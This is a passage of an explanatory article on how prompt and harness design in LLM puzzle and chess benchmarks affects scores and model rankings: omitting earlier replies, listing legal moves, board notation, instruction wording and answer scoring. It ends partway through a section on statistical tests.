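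A test with definite answers supports the idea that a model's old replies can reduce its accuracy. The test used 103 school maths problems that Laban and Hayashi had split into pieces. The models recovered part of their lost accuracy when the researchers omitted the earlier replies. In some failures, a detail the model had invented in an early turn carried through to the final answer.

Huang and colleagues also looked for such carry-over in GPT-5.2's replies to the real chats. Another model flagged it in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%). In one example, a program kept a setting from an earlier method after the user had asked for a different one. To test whether length caused the problem, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The flagged problem disappeared in all 96 cases.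 In one of them, GPT-5.2 called its earlier replies "unrelated garbage text" and apologised for them.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can't carry over a faulty setting from a reply that no longer contains it, so the test was almost certain to come out this way. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history. The test shows where these particular errors came from, but it doesn't rule out that length itself also does harm.

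### Whether 2026 models still show the effect

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested gpt-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, all models from 2026. It used Laban and Hayashi's split-up tasks and a test in which a customer-service agent solves telephone problems by running diagnostic tools.

| Model | Split-up tasks, full history | Split-up tasks, replies omitted | Tool use, full history | Tool use, replies omitted |
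|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 60.4% | 74.5% | 68.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4% | 68.2% | 78.9% | 0% |

All three models still scored 8 to 18 points higher on the split-up tasks without their earlier replies. In the tool test, the results of each diagnostic check appeared only in the turns the researchers removed, so the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. Mastermind has the same problem, because deleting the turns also deletes the clues.

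The comparison on the split-up tasks is well controlled, because both conditions started from the same recorded conversation and the model rewrote only the last turn. But the researchers had selected tasks that an earlier model often failed, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary tasks. A test on a complete set of 107 database tasks avoids this problem, and in it the smaller gpt-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full history and 69.2% with its replies removed.

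The study also found that a model can pick up an outdated interpretation from another model's replies. The researchers had a second model collect the user's requirements and pass them to the first, using GPT-5-mini in both roles. When the second model was given only the user's messages, the first solved 80% of a small set of maths problems. When it was also given the first model's replies, the rate fell to 40%, below the 60% the first model achieved without help. Instructing the second model to ignore those replies did not fix this.

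Summaries can preserve a mistake in the same way. On the 107 database tasks, gpt-5.4-mini scored 53.3% when a model faithfully condensed each turn, slightly less than with the full history. Huang and colleagues had better results with summaries, probably because many of their cases involved long replies that distracted the model from a new question. A one-sentence summary removes most of that text, but it keeps the wrong answer if it includes the claim that the boy needs three hours to make his snowballs.

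It is less clear whether recent models have this problem with puzzles. The split-up tasks encourage a model to answer an incomplete question, and that answer becomes outdated when the next piece arrives. A puzzle with complete rules doesn't do this. The Qwen3 thinking models showed no harm from earlier errors on the running-total task, which also had complete rules from the start, and GPT-5.2 did better at Checkers Jumping when it could see some of its earlier steps. But a wrong opening in Bridges badly misled DeepSeek V3.2, which is also a reasoning model.

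None of these studies has a reasoning model play a puzzle move by move, with the same board shown each turn, both with and without its earlier replies. The retries in the 8-puzzle study gave models a fresh board, but also extra attempts. The gain from omitting replies also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the 2026 study of split-up tasks, GPT-5-mini rose from 15.8% to 73.7% on programming tasks that the researchers chose for their frequent failures with the full history. On the complete set of database tasks, gpt-5.4-mini gained only 13 points. Neither result helps much to explain the jump of 90 to 100 points on Tidy Tower in *PUZZLEPLEX*, because that puzzle's rules were complete from the start and there may have been no earlier replies to omit.

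## Listing the legal moves

A harness that sends the current board can also list the legal moves, so the model only has to choose among them. In the *PUZZLEPLEX* experiment, adding this list was the only change that clearly helped on SudoKill, especially for GPT-4.1, which often broke the rules. The best evidence on such lists comes from chess, where researchers have tested models with and without them.

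### What the list takes over

To find the legal moves in chess, a player has to locate each piece, know how it moves, see which squares are blocked and rule out moves that expose the king to capture. Liu and colleagues measured much of this skill in *ChessArena* by showing models a board, naming one square and asking for every legal move of the piece on it. Of the moves o3 gave, 98.5% were legal, and it found 98.5% of the legal moves. The corresponding figures were 89.3% and 92.1% for GPT-4.1, and 14.1% and 18.8% for the small model Qwen3-8B. A prompt that lists the legal moves therefore gives o3 very little that it couldn't work out itself, but most of the moves it gives Qwen3-8B are ones the model would have missed.

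The list can also reveal the state. The entry e2e4, for example, shows that the player has a piece on e2 that can move to e4. This matters in *ChessArena*'s blindfold mode, where the model never sees the board. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, gave a legal move in 43.6% of blindfold positions without the list and 97.8% with it. The list also raised the share of its moves that were among the three best from 12.9% to 32.1%. When the model could see the board, the list raised that share only from 36.0% to 39.1%.

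In some puzzles, listing the legal moves reveals part of the solution. If only one digit fits a Sudoku cell, a list of legal placements has a single entry for that cell, and that entry must be right. A model could fill in many easy grids by looking for such entries, without further reasoning.

The list also raises the score a player can get by guessing. A chessboard has 64 squares, so there are 4,032 ways to name a starting square and a different destination. In one position that Liu and colleagues print, 37 of these are legal, so a player naming squares at random would make a legal move less than 1% of the time, while one choosing at random from the list would always do so. Any model that receives the list should therefore do better than random choice from the list before its score counts as evidence of skill.

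### How illegal moves add up

Suppose that each move a model makes is illegal with probability *p*, and that one illegal move ends the run. If errors on different moves are independent, the model makes *n* legal moves in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of an illegal move | Survives 10 moves | Survives 20 moves | Survives 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
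| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.01% |

Listing the legal moves helps most in long puzzles and for models that often break the rules. A model that makes an illegal move 5% of the time will fail about seven out of eight 40-move puzzles for this reason alone.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much a list can help by preventing illegal moves. If a model would solve a share *s* of the puzzles if it made no illegal moves, it solves about *s*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> without the list and at most *s* with it, unless the list also improves its choice of moves. With *p* at 5% and 40 moves, the success rate could rise almost eightfold. But if the model can't find a solution even among legal moves, *s* is zero and preventing illegal moves doesn't raise the success rate.

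Many harnesses let a model try again after an illegal move, which should make the list less important. If each of three attempts had an independent 5% chance of being illegal, the model would fail to find a legal move about once in 8,000 turns and would survive 40 moves 99.5% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misreads a position may misread it again on the next attempt.

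### Chess against a random opponent

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play against an opponent that chose its moves at random. At each turn, the model could request the board or the list of legal moves, or make a move. The prompt contained no earlier moves. A model lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid reply, and a game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

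The researchers then varied this setup for two reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at their low reasoning setting. They ran 30 games in each condition. The scores below count a draw as half a win, so a player choosing random moves from the list would score about 50%.

| Setup | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: board and list on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| List always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
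| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Board and list always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board drawn with plain letters, list on request | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board as a FEN code, list on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board as a FEN code, no list | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard, plus the previous moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Board and list always in the prompt, plus the previous moves | 66.7% | 95.0% |

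Removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score by 8.3 points, from 95.0% to 86.7%, when the board was given in FEN, a one-line code that includes whether castling is still allowed. Kolasani and colleagues report this comparison in an appendix. In the main text, they instead compare the 86.7% with o4-mini's 73.3% in the standard setup, which included the list, and suggest that some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because the board format changed too. The standard board uses chess symbols, which don't show whether castling is still allowed, so the researchers switched to FEN when they removed the list.

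That drop could be chance, since it amounts to five wins turning into draws. Grok 3 Mini's drop from 63.3% to 36.7% is much less likely to be chance. It won eight more games than it lost with the list, and lost eight more than it won without it. Illegal moves probably caused most of these losses, since the random opponent almost never checkmated a reasoning model. In 52 games with the standard setup, where the list was available, Grok 3 Mini never lost by failing to make a valid move.

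How the model obtained the list of legal moves also mattered. In the standard setup, o4-mini could already ask for the list at every turn, yet its score rose by 20 points when the list was always in the prompt. Some of that gain may come from turns when it would not have asked. The rest must come from sparing it an extra exchange with the harness. Changing the board to FEN raised o4-mini's score by nearly 22 points and Grok 3 Mini's by almost nothing, so for o4-mini the board's format mattered more than whether it could get the list.

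Adding the previous moves had a mixed effect. In the standard setup, it reduced blunders, defined as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 30 points, from 11.2% to 1.6% of moves for o4-mini and from 9.1% to 3.5% for Grok 3 Mini. But o4-mini's score rose by only 3.4 points, and when the prompt already included the board and the list, adding the previous moves slightly lowered both models' scores.

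Most models that weren't trained to reason did no better than random play, even though a list of legal moves was available on request. GPT-4 32K scored 48.5%, and 97% of its games reached the move limit. It wrote fewer than seven tokens per move on average, hardly more than the move itself. The prompt's instruction to respond with the action encouraged such short replies.

### Legal moves and good moves

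*ChessArena* shows how listing the legal moves affects games between models. Liu and colleagues gave the list to most of their models because those models could not play effectively without it, and they tested some of them both with and without it. A player whose reply was illegal or unreadable could retry five times before forfeiting. Ratings work as in human chess, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them.

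| Model | Illegal replies, without → with list | Unreadable replies, without → with list | Rating, without → with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% → 0.5% | 38.5% → 31.8% | 1616 → 1819 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 8.7% → 0.3% | 16.9% → 2.1% | 1743 → 1830 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.4% → 1.6% | 9.8% → 5.0% | 1623 → 1686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% → 0.5% | 1.4% → 0.5% | 1482 → 1553 |

The list nearly eliminated illegal moves and made unreadable replies less common, though Gemini still gave many. All four ratings rose, but each model's two ratings have overlapping margins of error. DeepSeek-V3 gained only 71 points, even though 40.8% of its replies were illegal without the list. The retries probably kept it in many games that a stricter harness would have ended.

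The random player, which always chose from the list, was rated 1524. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly below it without the list and slightly above it with the list, but neither difference is clear. Some models stayed below the random player even with the list, including Qwen3-235B at 1483 and Qwen3-8B at 1335.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues checked whether the list helps a model find good moves as well as legal ones. They gave models 1,000 positions from the games and asked for one move in each. They counted a move as good if the chess program Stockfish ranked it among the three best, and counted illegal moves as not good.

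| Model | Legal, without → with list | Among the three best, without → with list |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% → 99.6% | 62.0% → 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% → 99.4% | 40.5% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% → 100.0% | 23.7% → 32.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% → 97.5% | 29.3% → 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% → 99.6% | 18.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% → 89.8% | 17.0% → 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 96.2% | 2.1% → 13.4% |
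| Random player | 100.0% (with list) | 14.8% (with list) |

Every model gave more legal moves with the list, but o3, Gemini and GPT-4.1 gave fewer good ones. GPT-4.1 found more good moves without the list even though more than a quarter of its moves were then illegal. Among its legal moves, 41% were good without the list and 27% with it. That comparison exaggerates the list's harm, since the positions in which GPT-4.1 found a legal move unaided were probably easier.

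Drops of about three points could be chance in a test of this size. Even if the drops are real, the three models may not play worse with the list, since avoiding an illegal move can be worth more than occasionally finding the best one. When Liu and colleagues compared each choice with the average legal move, scoring illegal moves as zero, GPT-4.1 did considerably better with the list and o3 did equally well either way.

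Listing the legal moves raised Qwen3-8B's share of good moves from 2.1% to 13.4%, but random choices from the list score 14.8%, so the gain isn't evidence of better chess. After Liu and colleagues trained this model on chess, it found a good move in 40.2% of positions with the list and 20.2% without it. Examples from its training had included the list, so the model may have learned to rely on it.

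### Whether models stop thinking

Liu and colleagues suggest that giving a model a list of the legal moves can lead it to choose worse ones. They observed that general-purpose models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 often answered immediately when they had the list. Without it, the same models went through the position piece by piece and often found a better move.

Their printed example doesn't support the second part of this claim. With the list, Qwen3-235B answered at once by pushing a pawn. Without it, the model reasoned longer, comparing five candidate moves, and decided to move its bishop to c4, which Liu and colleagues call the better choice. But it then wrote f1f4, a move that the bishop on f1 can't make. Copying the correct entry, f1c4, from the list in the other prompt would have prevented the mistake.

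Skipped reasoning also can't explain all the drops in the share of good moves. GPT-4.1's share fell by about the same amount in *ChessArena*'s bullet mode, from 28.7% to 25.0%, although that mode forbids written reasoning with or without the list. The other two models with lower shares, o3 and Gemini, are reasoning models. Qwen3-235B, one of the models that reportedly skipped their reasoning, found more good moves with the list.

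Liu and colleagues don't report how often models skipped their reasoning or how much this lowered their success. An evaluator could test this by requiring the same amount of written analysis with and without the list of legal moves.

### Illegal moves despite the list

Giving a model a list of the legal moves doesn't guarantee that it will choose one. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the complete list in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. A model lost if it made ten illegal moves in a row on the same turn.

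In chess, Mistral 7B lost 96.2% of its games through illegal moves, GPT-3.5 Turbo 85.7% and GPT-4o mini 38.9%. Among the stronger models, GPT-4o lost 5.3% this way, and o1-preview never made an illegal move. The published table puts percent signs above values such as 0.962 and 0.053, but these must be fractions, because 0.053% would mean one loss in nearly 1,900 games.

GPT-4o mini's repeated errors were not independent. It made about 17 illegal moves per 100 turns. If each attempt had a separate 17.2% chance of being illegal, ten illegal attempts in a row would happen about once in 44 million turns, but this happened in more than a third of its games. The model must have got stuck in certain positions, perhaps repeating the same illegal move.

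Even very short lists didn't prevent errors. Llama 3 70B made 41 illegal moves per 100 turns in tic-tac-toe, where there are at most nine moves to choose from, but only 4.5 in chess. *SPIN-Bench* suggests that tic-tac-toe is harder for models than Connect Four because a move needs two coordinates instead of one. That doesn't explain why Llama 3 70B made fewer errors in chess, where a move also needs two squares. A problem with the answer format seems more likely. *SPIN-Bench* didn't test models without the list, so its figures don't show how many errors the list prevented.

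*LLM CHESS* also recorded illegal moves right after the model had received the list. Illegal moves made up about 38% of the mistakes, and the other 62% were replies in which the harness could not find a valid action.

### When legality is not the main difficulty

In Bridges, a model can follow every rule for many moves and still reach a dead end. The tool experiment in *TopoBench* suggests that a list of legal moves adds little in such a puzzle. On the 50 hard puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 40% in a single reply but only 26% with a program that drew the board. It solved 42% with a structured summary of the state, such as how many bridges each island still needed, and 44% with a list of legal moves.

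The last two scores differ by one puzzle, and the list beat the single reply by only two puzzles. The recovery from 26% is more meaningful because it suggests that the model used exact facts about the board much better than a drawing of it. In their introduction, Maniparambil and colleagues report a larger gain from structured information, about ten points over the version without tools, and conclude that the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from the grid.

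Their analysis of the model's reasoning helps explain why a list would add so little. Only 2–7% of the chains of thought they examined contained a move that broke a rule. The most harmful openings in the Bridges injection experiment broke no obvious rule, and a list of legal moves doesn't prevent such mistakes because it includes the wrong bridges too.

Schepanowski and Ling gave four models the current 8-puzzle board, the previous move and a list of the legal moves, and asked for the next move. The program applied it and repeated the request, up to 50 times. No model solved any of the 50 boards, although GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of them in its best single-reply condition. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini instead reached the limit of 50 requests in 68% of runs. It made nearly 47 legal moves on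 average, but these brought the tiles a total of only about six squares closer to their places.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out the legal moves. But providing a list of those moves was only one of several changes from the single-reply test, and the other changes better explain the failure.

One change was to make the model choose each move in a separate call. In a single reply, GPT-5-Thinking could work out a complete route, but here it had to plan again after every move without seeing its earlier plan. Separate calls had worked well for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, but those prompts explained the best strategy, while the 8-puzzle prompt asked for the move that "makes the most progress toward the goal". Many boards require moving a tile away from its place first, and a model that looks only for immediate progress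 may undo that move on the next call.

Loops were harder to avoid because the prompt showed only the last move, while returning to any earlier board ended the run. A model could follow the instruction not to undo its last move and still return to an older board that the prompt didn't show. This takes at least 12 moves, for example by moving the empty space three times around the same block of four squares. Shorter loops must include a direct reversal, which the prompt forbade, but loops of 12 or more moves are not evidence that a model ignored its instructions.

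The answer format was also stricter, since the model had to reply with a single number and no explanation. Reasoning models can still think before they reply, but Llama could reason only in its reply, so the format removed its chain of thought.

The list itself probably had little effect. The 8-puzzle never has more than four legal moves, and they are easy to find when the current board is in the prompt. Choosing at random from the list would not solve these boards, because a player with only two to four options will soon reverse a move and end the run. To measure the effect of the list, an evaluator would have to run the same move-by-move test without it. A harness could also prevent loops by leaving out any move that leads back to an earlier board, but it would then be doing part of the search.

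## When the prompt changes which model comes first

Evaluators often use puzzle scores to decide which of two models is better. If a change to the prompt helps one model more than the other, the gap between their scores changes, and the model that was behind may end up ahead. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the prompt depends on the model. A change that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't affect which model comes first.

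The SudoKill scores at the normal level in *PUZZLEPLEX* are a simple example:

| Model | Baseline | With legal moves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With the baseline prompt, o4-mini scored 0.20 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.10. Adding the list of legal moves raised o4-mini's score to 0.40 and GPT-4.1's to 0.70. The order reverses whenever the trailing model's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original lead, so models with similar scores are the easiest to reorder.

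The order also reversed on the easy level, where o4-mini led 0.40 to 0.30 at baseline and trailed 0.50 to 0.60 with the list, although chance may have played a part in such small samples. On Tidy Tower, both models scored zero at baseline, and the same list put o4-mini ahead by 0.40 on the easy towers and 0.60 on the normal ones. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a list by subtracting a fixed bonus from each model's score, because the bonus depends on the puzzle as well as the model.

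Both SudoKill rankings are valid. The baseline tests whether a model can follow the rules and choose a good move, and GPT-4.1 broke the rules more often than o4-mini across the benchmark. With the list, models need to do much less to follow the rules, so the ranking depends more on their choice of move.

Larger tests contain similar reversals. *ChessArena* tested models on 1,000 chess positions. Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 found one of the three best moves more often than DeepSeek-R1 (29.3% to 23.7%). With the list, DeepSeek-R1 led (32.7% to 25.9%). In Zhang and colleagues' maths test, Ministral 3 was about 20 points ahead of Gemma 4 without worked examples, but fell behind it with them.

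Long and colleagues also found a reversal when they had models write programs to play the puzzles. In two-player puzzles at the normal level, the small reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.68 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 when they played directly. When their programs played instead, QwQ-32B scored 0.34 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.72. More than half of QwQ-32B's runs in the programming test ended in a syntax error, meaning that the computer couldn't read the code. The second ranking therefore reflects skill at writing working code more than skill at playing. Leaving out ties, o4-mini won 71.4% of its games against GPT-4.1 in direct play, but only 49.8% when their programs played.

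### The same boards in a different notation

A prompt can change how models rank without adding information. The standard prompts in *TopoBench* show each puzzle in plain text, with one character per cell. Maniparambil and colleagues also gave the models the same puzzles as rows of comma-separated integers. The results below are for the three strongest models, with 150 puzzles of each kind.

| Puzzle | DeepSeek V3.2, text → integers | GPT-5 Mini, text → integers | Gemini 3 Flash, text → integers |
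|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 74.0% → 91.3% | 68.7% → 80.7% | 58.0% → 95.3% |
| Flow Free | 28.7% → 34.0% | 30.0% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 50.7% |
| Galaxies | 1.3% → 29.3% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 5.3% → 37.3% |
| Loopy | 8.7% → 16.0% | 10.7% → 22.7% | 6.0% → 13.3% |
| Pattern | 52.7% → 44.0% | 75.3% → 53.3% | 66.0% → 69.3% |
| Undead | 44.0% → 18.0% | 73.3% → 64.7% | 29.3% → 23.3% |

On Bridges, Gemini went from last of the three models to first. All three improved, but Gemini gained 37.3 points, compared with 17.3 for DeepSeek and 12.0 for GPT-5 Mini.

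DeepSeek had less room to improve because it already solved 74% of the puzzles, but Gemini also had the largest proportional drop in failures. Gemini's failures fell from 63 puzzles to seven, DeepSeek's from 39 to 13 and GPT-5 Mini's from 47 to 29.

The evidence that Gemini caught up with DeepSeek is stronger than the evidence that Gemini overtook it. In plain text, DeepSeek solved 24 more puzzles than Gemini, which is unlikely to be luck. With integers, Gemini solved six more than DeepSeek, which could be luck. Gemini's new lead of 22 puzzles over GPT-5 Mini is much less likely to be luck.

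The order of the three models changed with the prompt on four of the six kinds of puzzle, and the leader changed on three. The leader changed most clearly on Pattern, also known as a nonogram, where the player fills in cells to match clues about the lengths of the filled runs in each row and column. GPT-5 Mini led Gemini by nine points in plain text and trailed it by 16 with integers. Adding a picture of the puzzle to the plain text also put Gemini ahead, because GPT-5 Mini lost 18 points and Gemini gained almost seven.

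Averaging over all six puzzles hides most, but not all, of these changes. In plain text, GPT-5 Mini solved 46.2% of the 900 puzzles, DeepSeek 34.9% and Gemini 34.6%. With integers, GPT-5 Mini solved 49.0%, Gemini 48.2% and DeepSeek 38.8%. GPT-5 Mini still came first, but its lead over Gemini shrank from 105 puzzles to seven.

### Why notation matters

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to tokenization, which divides a text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokenizer often combines neighbouring characters into one token. Suppose a grid has the rows "2...3" and ".1.2.", and the tokenizer combines the three dots in the first row. That row becomes three tokens, while the second might become five. The fourth cell is then its own token in the second row but only part of a token in the first.

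A person sees at once when two cells are in the same column, but the model receives the grid as one long sequence of tokens and has to work out which cells line up. This matters in Bridges because some bridges are vertical.

If the rows are instead written as "2,0,0,0,3" and "0,1,0,2,0", each number and comma can be a separate token. Each row then has nine tokens, and the fourth cell is always the seventh token. The prompt is longer, but the columns are easier to follow.

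This explanation fits Bridges and Galaxies, where the gains were largest. It doesn't explain why integers lowered scores on Undead, the puzzle with monsters and mirrors. DeepSeek's score there fell by 26 points, well beyond the margin of error. The drops for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini were small enough to be due to chance.

Results from a second integer format suggest that aligning cells with tokens doesn't fully explain the scores. This format kept the alignment but put the same kind of numbers inside the square brackets of JSON, a common data format. On Undead, Gemini solved 23.3% of puzzles with the commas alone and 4.0% with the brackets. Alignment can't account for that difference, because both formats had it.

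The numbers may have obscured useful information. If the text version drew a mirror as a slash, the slash showed which way the mirror leaned, but a code number would not. The model would have to keep track of what each number stood for and, in Undead and Pattern, distinguish these codes from the clues, which are also numbers.

Familiarity may also have contributed to the gains on other puzzles. The bracketed format resembles the one used for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and models may have seen many such grids in training. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that a format's effect depends on both the tokenizer and the training text. An evaluator could separate the two by keeping the original symbols and putting a comma between them, which would align the cells without turning them into numbers.

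### When every model scores zero

A prompt can also make a puzzle so hard that the scores can't rank the models, which is called a floor effect. In *PUZZLEPLEX*, for example, nearly all the baseline scores for Tidy Tower are zero. A model that came close to solving some of the towers would get the same zero as one that came nowhere near.

Converting the scores into ratings doesn't help. Long and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, as used in chess, by comparing the models' scores on each puzzle in pairs. On the easy towers, all eleven models tied at zero, but their ratings still ranged from 956.1 to 956.4. Gemma-3-27B had the highest rating and o4-mini the lowest. These differences don't show which model is better at the puzzle. They probably come from the order in which the program made the comparisons, because Elo ratings change after each one.

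An easier prompt can reveal a difference between models that both score near zero on a harder one. In plain text, OLMo 3.1 32B solved four of the 150 Bridges puzzles and Qwen3-32B solved three. With integers, OLMo solved five and Qwen solved 26.

Galaxies, in which the player divides a grid into symmetrical regions, is a similar case. No model solved any of the medium or hard puzzles in plain text. With integers, Gemini solved 56 of the 150 puzzles. Only 50 of the 150 were easy, so at least six of those it solved were medium or hard. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, solved nothing in plain text and only five puzzles with integers, all in Flow Free, where the player joins matching dots with paths, so its zero scores seem to have had little to do with the notation.

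The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where the prompt makes the puzzle too easy to separate the models. Without the interaction history, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both solved every easy tower. They also tied at the baseline, and only the prompts in between, such as the one listing legal moves, separated them.

### Rewording the instructions

Outside puzzles, researchers have tested whether rewording a question changes how models rank. The largest early test, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) in *State of What Art?*, used models that are now old and mostly small. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase the instructions for 25 language tasks and removed the versions that no longer described the task correctly, which left roughly 200 wordings per task. They then tested up to 16 models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, on these wordings, using 100 examples of each task.

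On one task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models with one prompt wording and ninth with another. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46%.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of wordings that produced mostly conflicting rankings of the models. But 200 wordings make 19,900 pairs, and each score came from only 100 examples, so a few pairs could conflict strongly by chance.

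A measure called Kendall's *W* is more informative because it uses all the wordings. It is 1 if every wording puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ten simple tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the order depended heavily on the wording. On 15 harder tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87.

For the harder tasks, the prompts included an example of the answer format, and only the eleven largest models were tested. Either difference could explain why the rankings were more stable. The scoring program accepted only exact matches to the expected text, so without the example, a model could easily have lost points for a correct answer in the wrong format.

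### Right answers that the program misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that crude scoring causes much of this apparent sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 wordings. They scored the replies by each benchmark's usual method and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

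The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without reading a reply. Under this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models. When the judge graded replies instead, Gemma 2 averaged about 90%, and its accuracy hardly varied.

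Hua and colleagues measured how well the model rankings from different prompt wordings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the average over all pairs of wordings, for the same four models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
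| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice. The judge needs a written reply, so the model can explain its answer before choosing an option, while the usual method allows no such reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write, rather than from how its answers are marked. NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, allows a more direct comparison because both methods score written answers. The usual method there counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, so it penalizes synonyms.

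Even with the judge, the rankings weren't stable on every test. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, the correlation was only 0.50 for the four open models. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three stronger commercial models. But a test can easily rank a strong model above a weak one, so the higher figure doesn't mean the order of the four similar models became more reliable.

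The wording also affected answers that people marked by hand. Annotators checked Gemma 2's replies to all 12 wordings of 50 questions from GPQA Diamond. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. Hua and colleagues had set the models to choose the most likely token each time, which removes the usual randomness, so the wording probably caused most of these differences. Average accuracy can still stay steady, because a new wording may correct some answers and spoil others.

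Crude scoring is less of a problem for puzzles. A program that checks a finished Sudoku doesn't have to recognize synonyms. Hua and colleagues also found that a careful program can be as reliable as a judge. On a set of maths problems, where the usual scoring program recognized different ways of writing the same expression, the correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a judge did the scoring.

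But programs that check puzzle answers can still miss those in an unexpected format. This probably contributed to the reversal between Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, because Gemma often left its answer outside the required box until the prompt included examples. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the Bridges results, because Maniparambil and colleagues' program repaired badly formatted answers where it could and accepted any solution that obeyed the rules.

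Their experiment also changed more than the wording. A model may follow 12 versions of an instruction equally well and still misread one drawing of a board much more often than another. Hua and colleagues' results should therefore reassure evaluators who worry about the phrasing of a rule, but much less so those who worry about the format of the board or a list of legal moves.

### Consistency in current models

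The strongest models of late 2026 still give different answers to very similar questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

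On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as solved only if the model answered all four variations correctly on every try. By this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the lowest score was 80.5%.

Some drop was inevitable, because the stricter measure requires many correct answers in a row. If each question gets four tries, a family of four questions requires 16 correct answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 61% of families. The actual average was much higher, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain families.

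The questions were also harder for these models than a random set of easy questions would be. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had got it wrong in four tries. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a puzzle in plain text doesn't test.

The exam measures consistency, not whether changing the prompt changes the models' ranking. Every model could lose points on the same variations and keep its rank. The leading models' scores differ by two points on a single try and by about 12 under the stricter measure, which requires them to be right every time. But a model may give a different answer because the question has changed or simply because it is answering again, and the stricter measure doesn't separate these causes.

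## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A model may score higher with a new prompt, or outscore another model, for reasons unrelated to the prompt's content. The difference may be due to chance. The evaluator may also have reported only the best of several results, allowed more computation in one condition, or put more work into one model than the other.

### Chance

With ten games per score, luck can easily move a score by 20 points. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising a difference between two scores would be if both conditions were equally good. It keeps the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often a random split between the conditions would be at least as uneven as the one observed.

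On easy Tidy Tower, for example, o4-mini had ten successes without the history and none with the baseline prompt. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten, and only two of them put all ten successes on the same side. The probability, known as the *p*-value, is therefore 2 ÷ 184,756, or about 0.00001. The same test gives very different answers for two of the SudoKill results:

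| Comparison | Successes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini on easy Tidy Tower, baseline against no history | 0/10 and 10/10 | 0.00001 |
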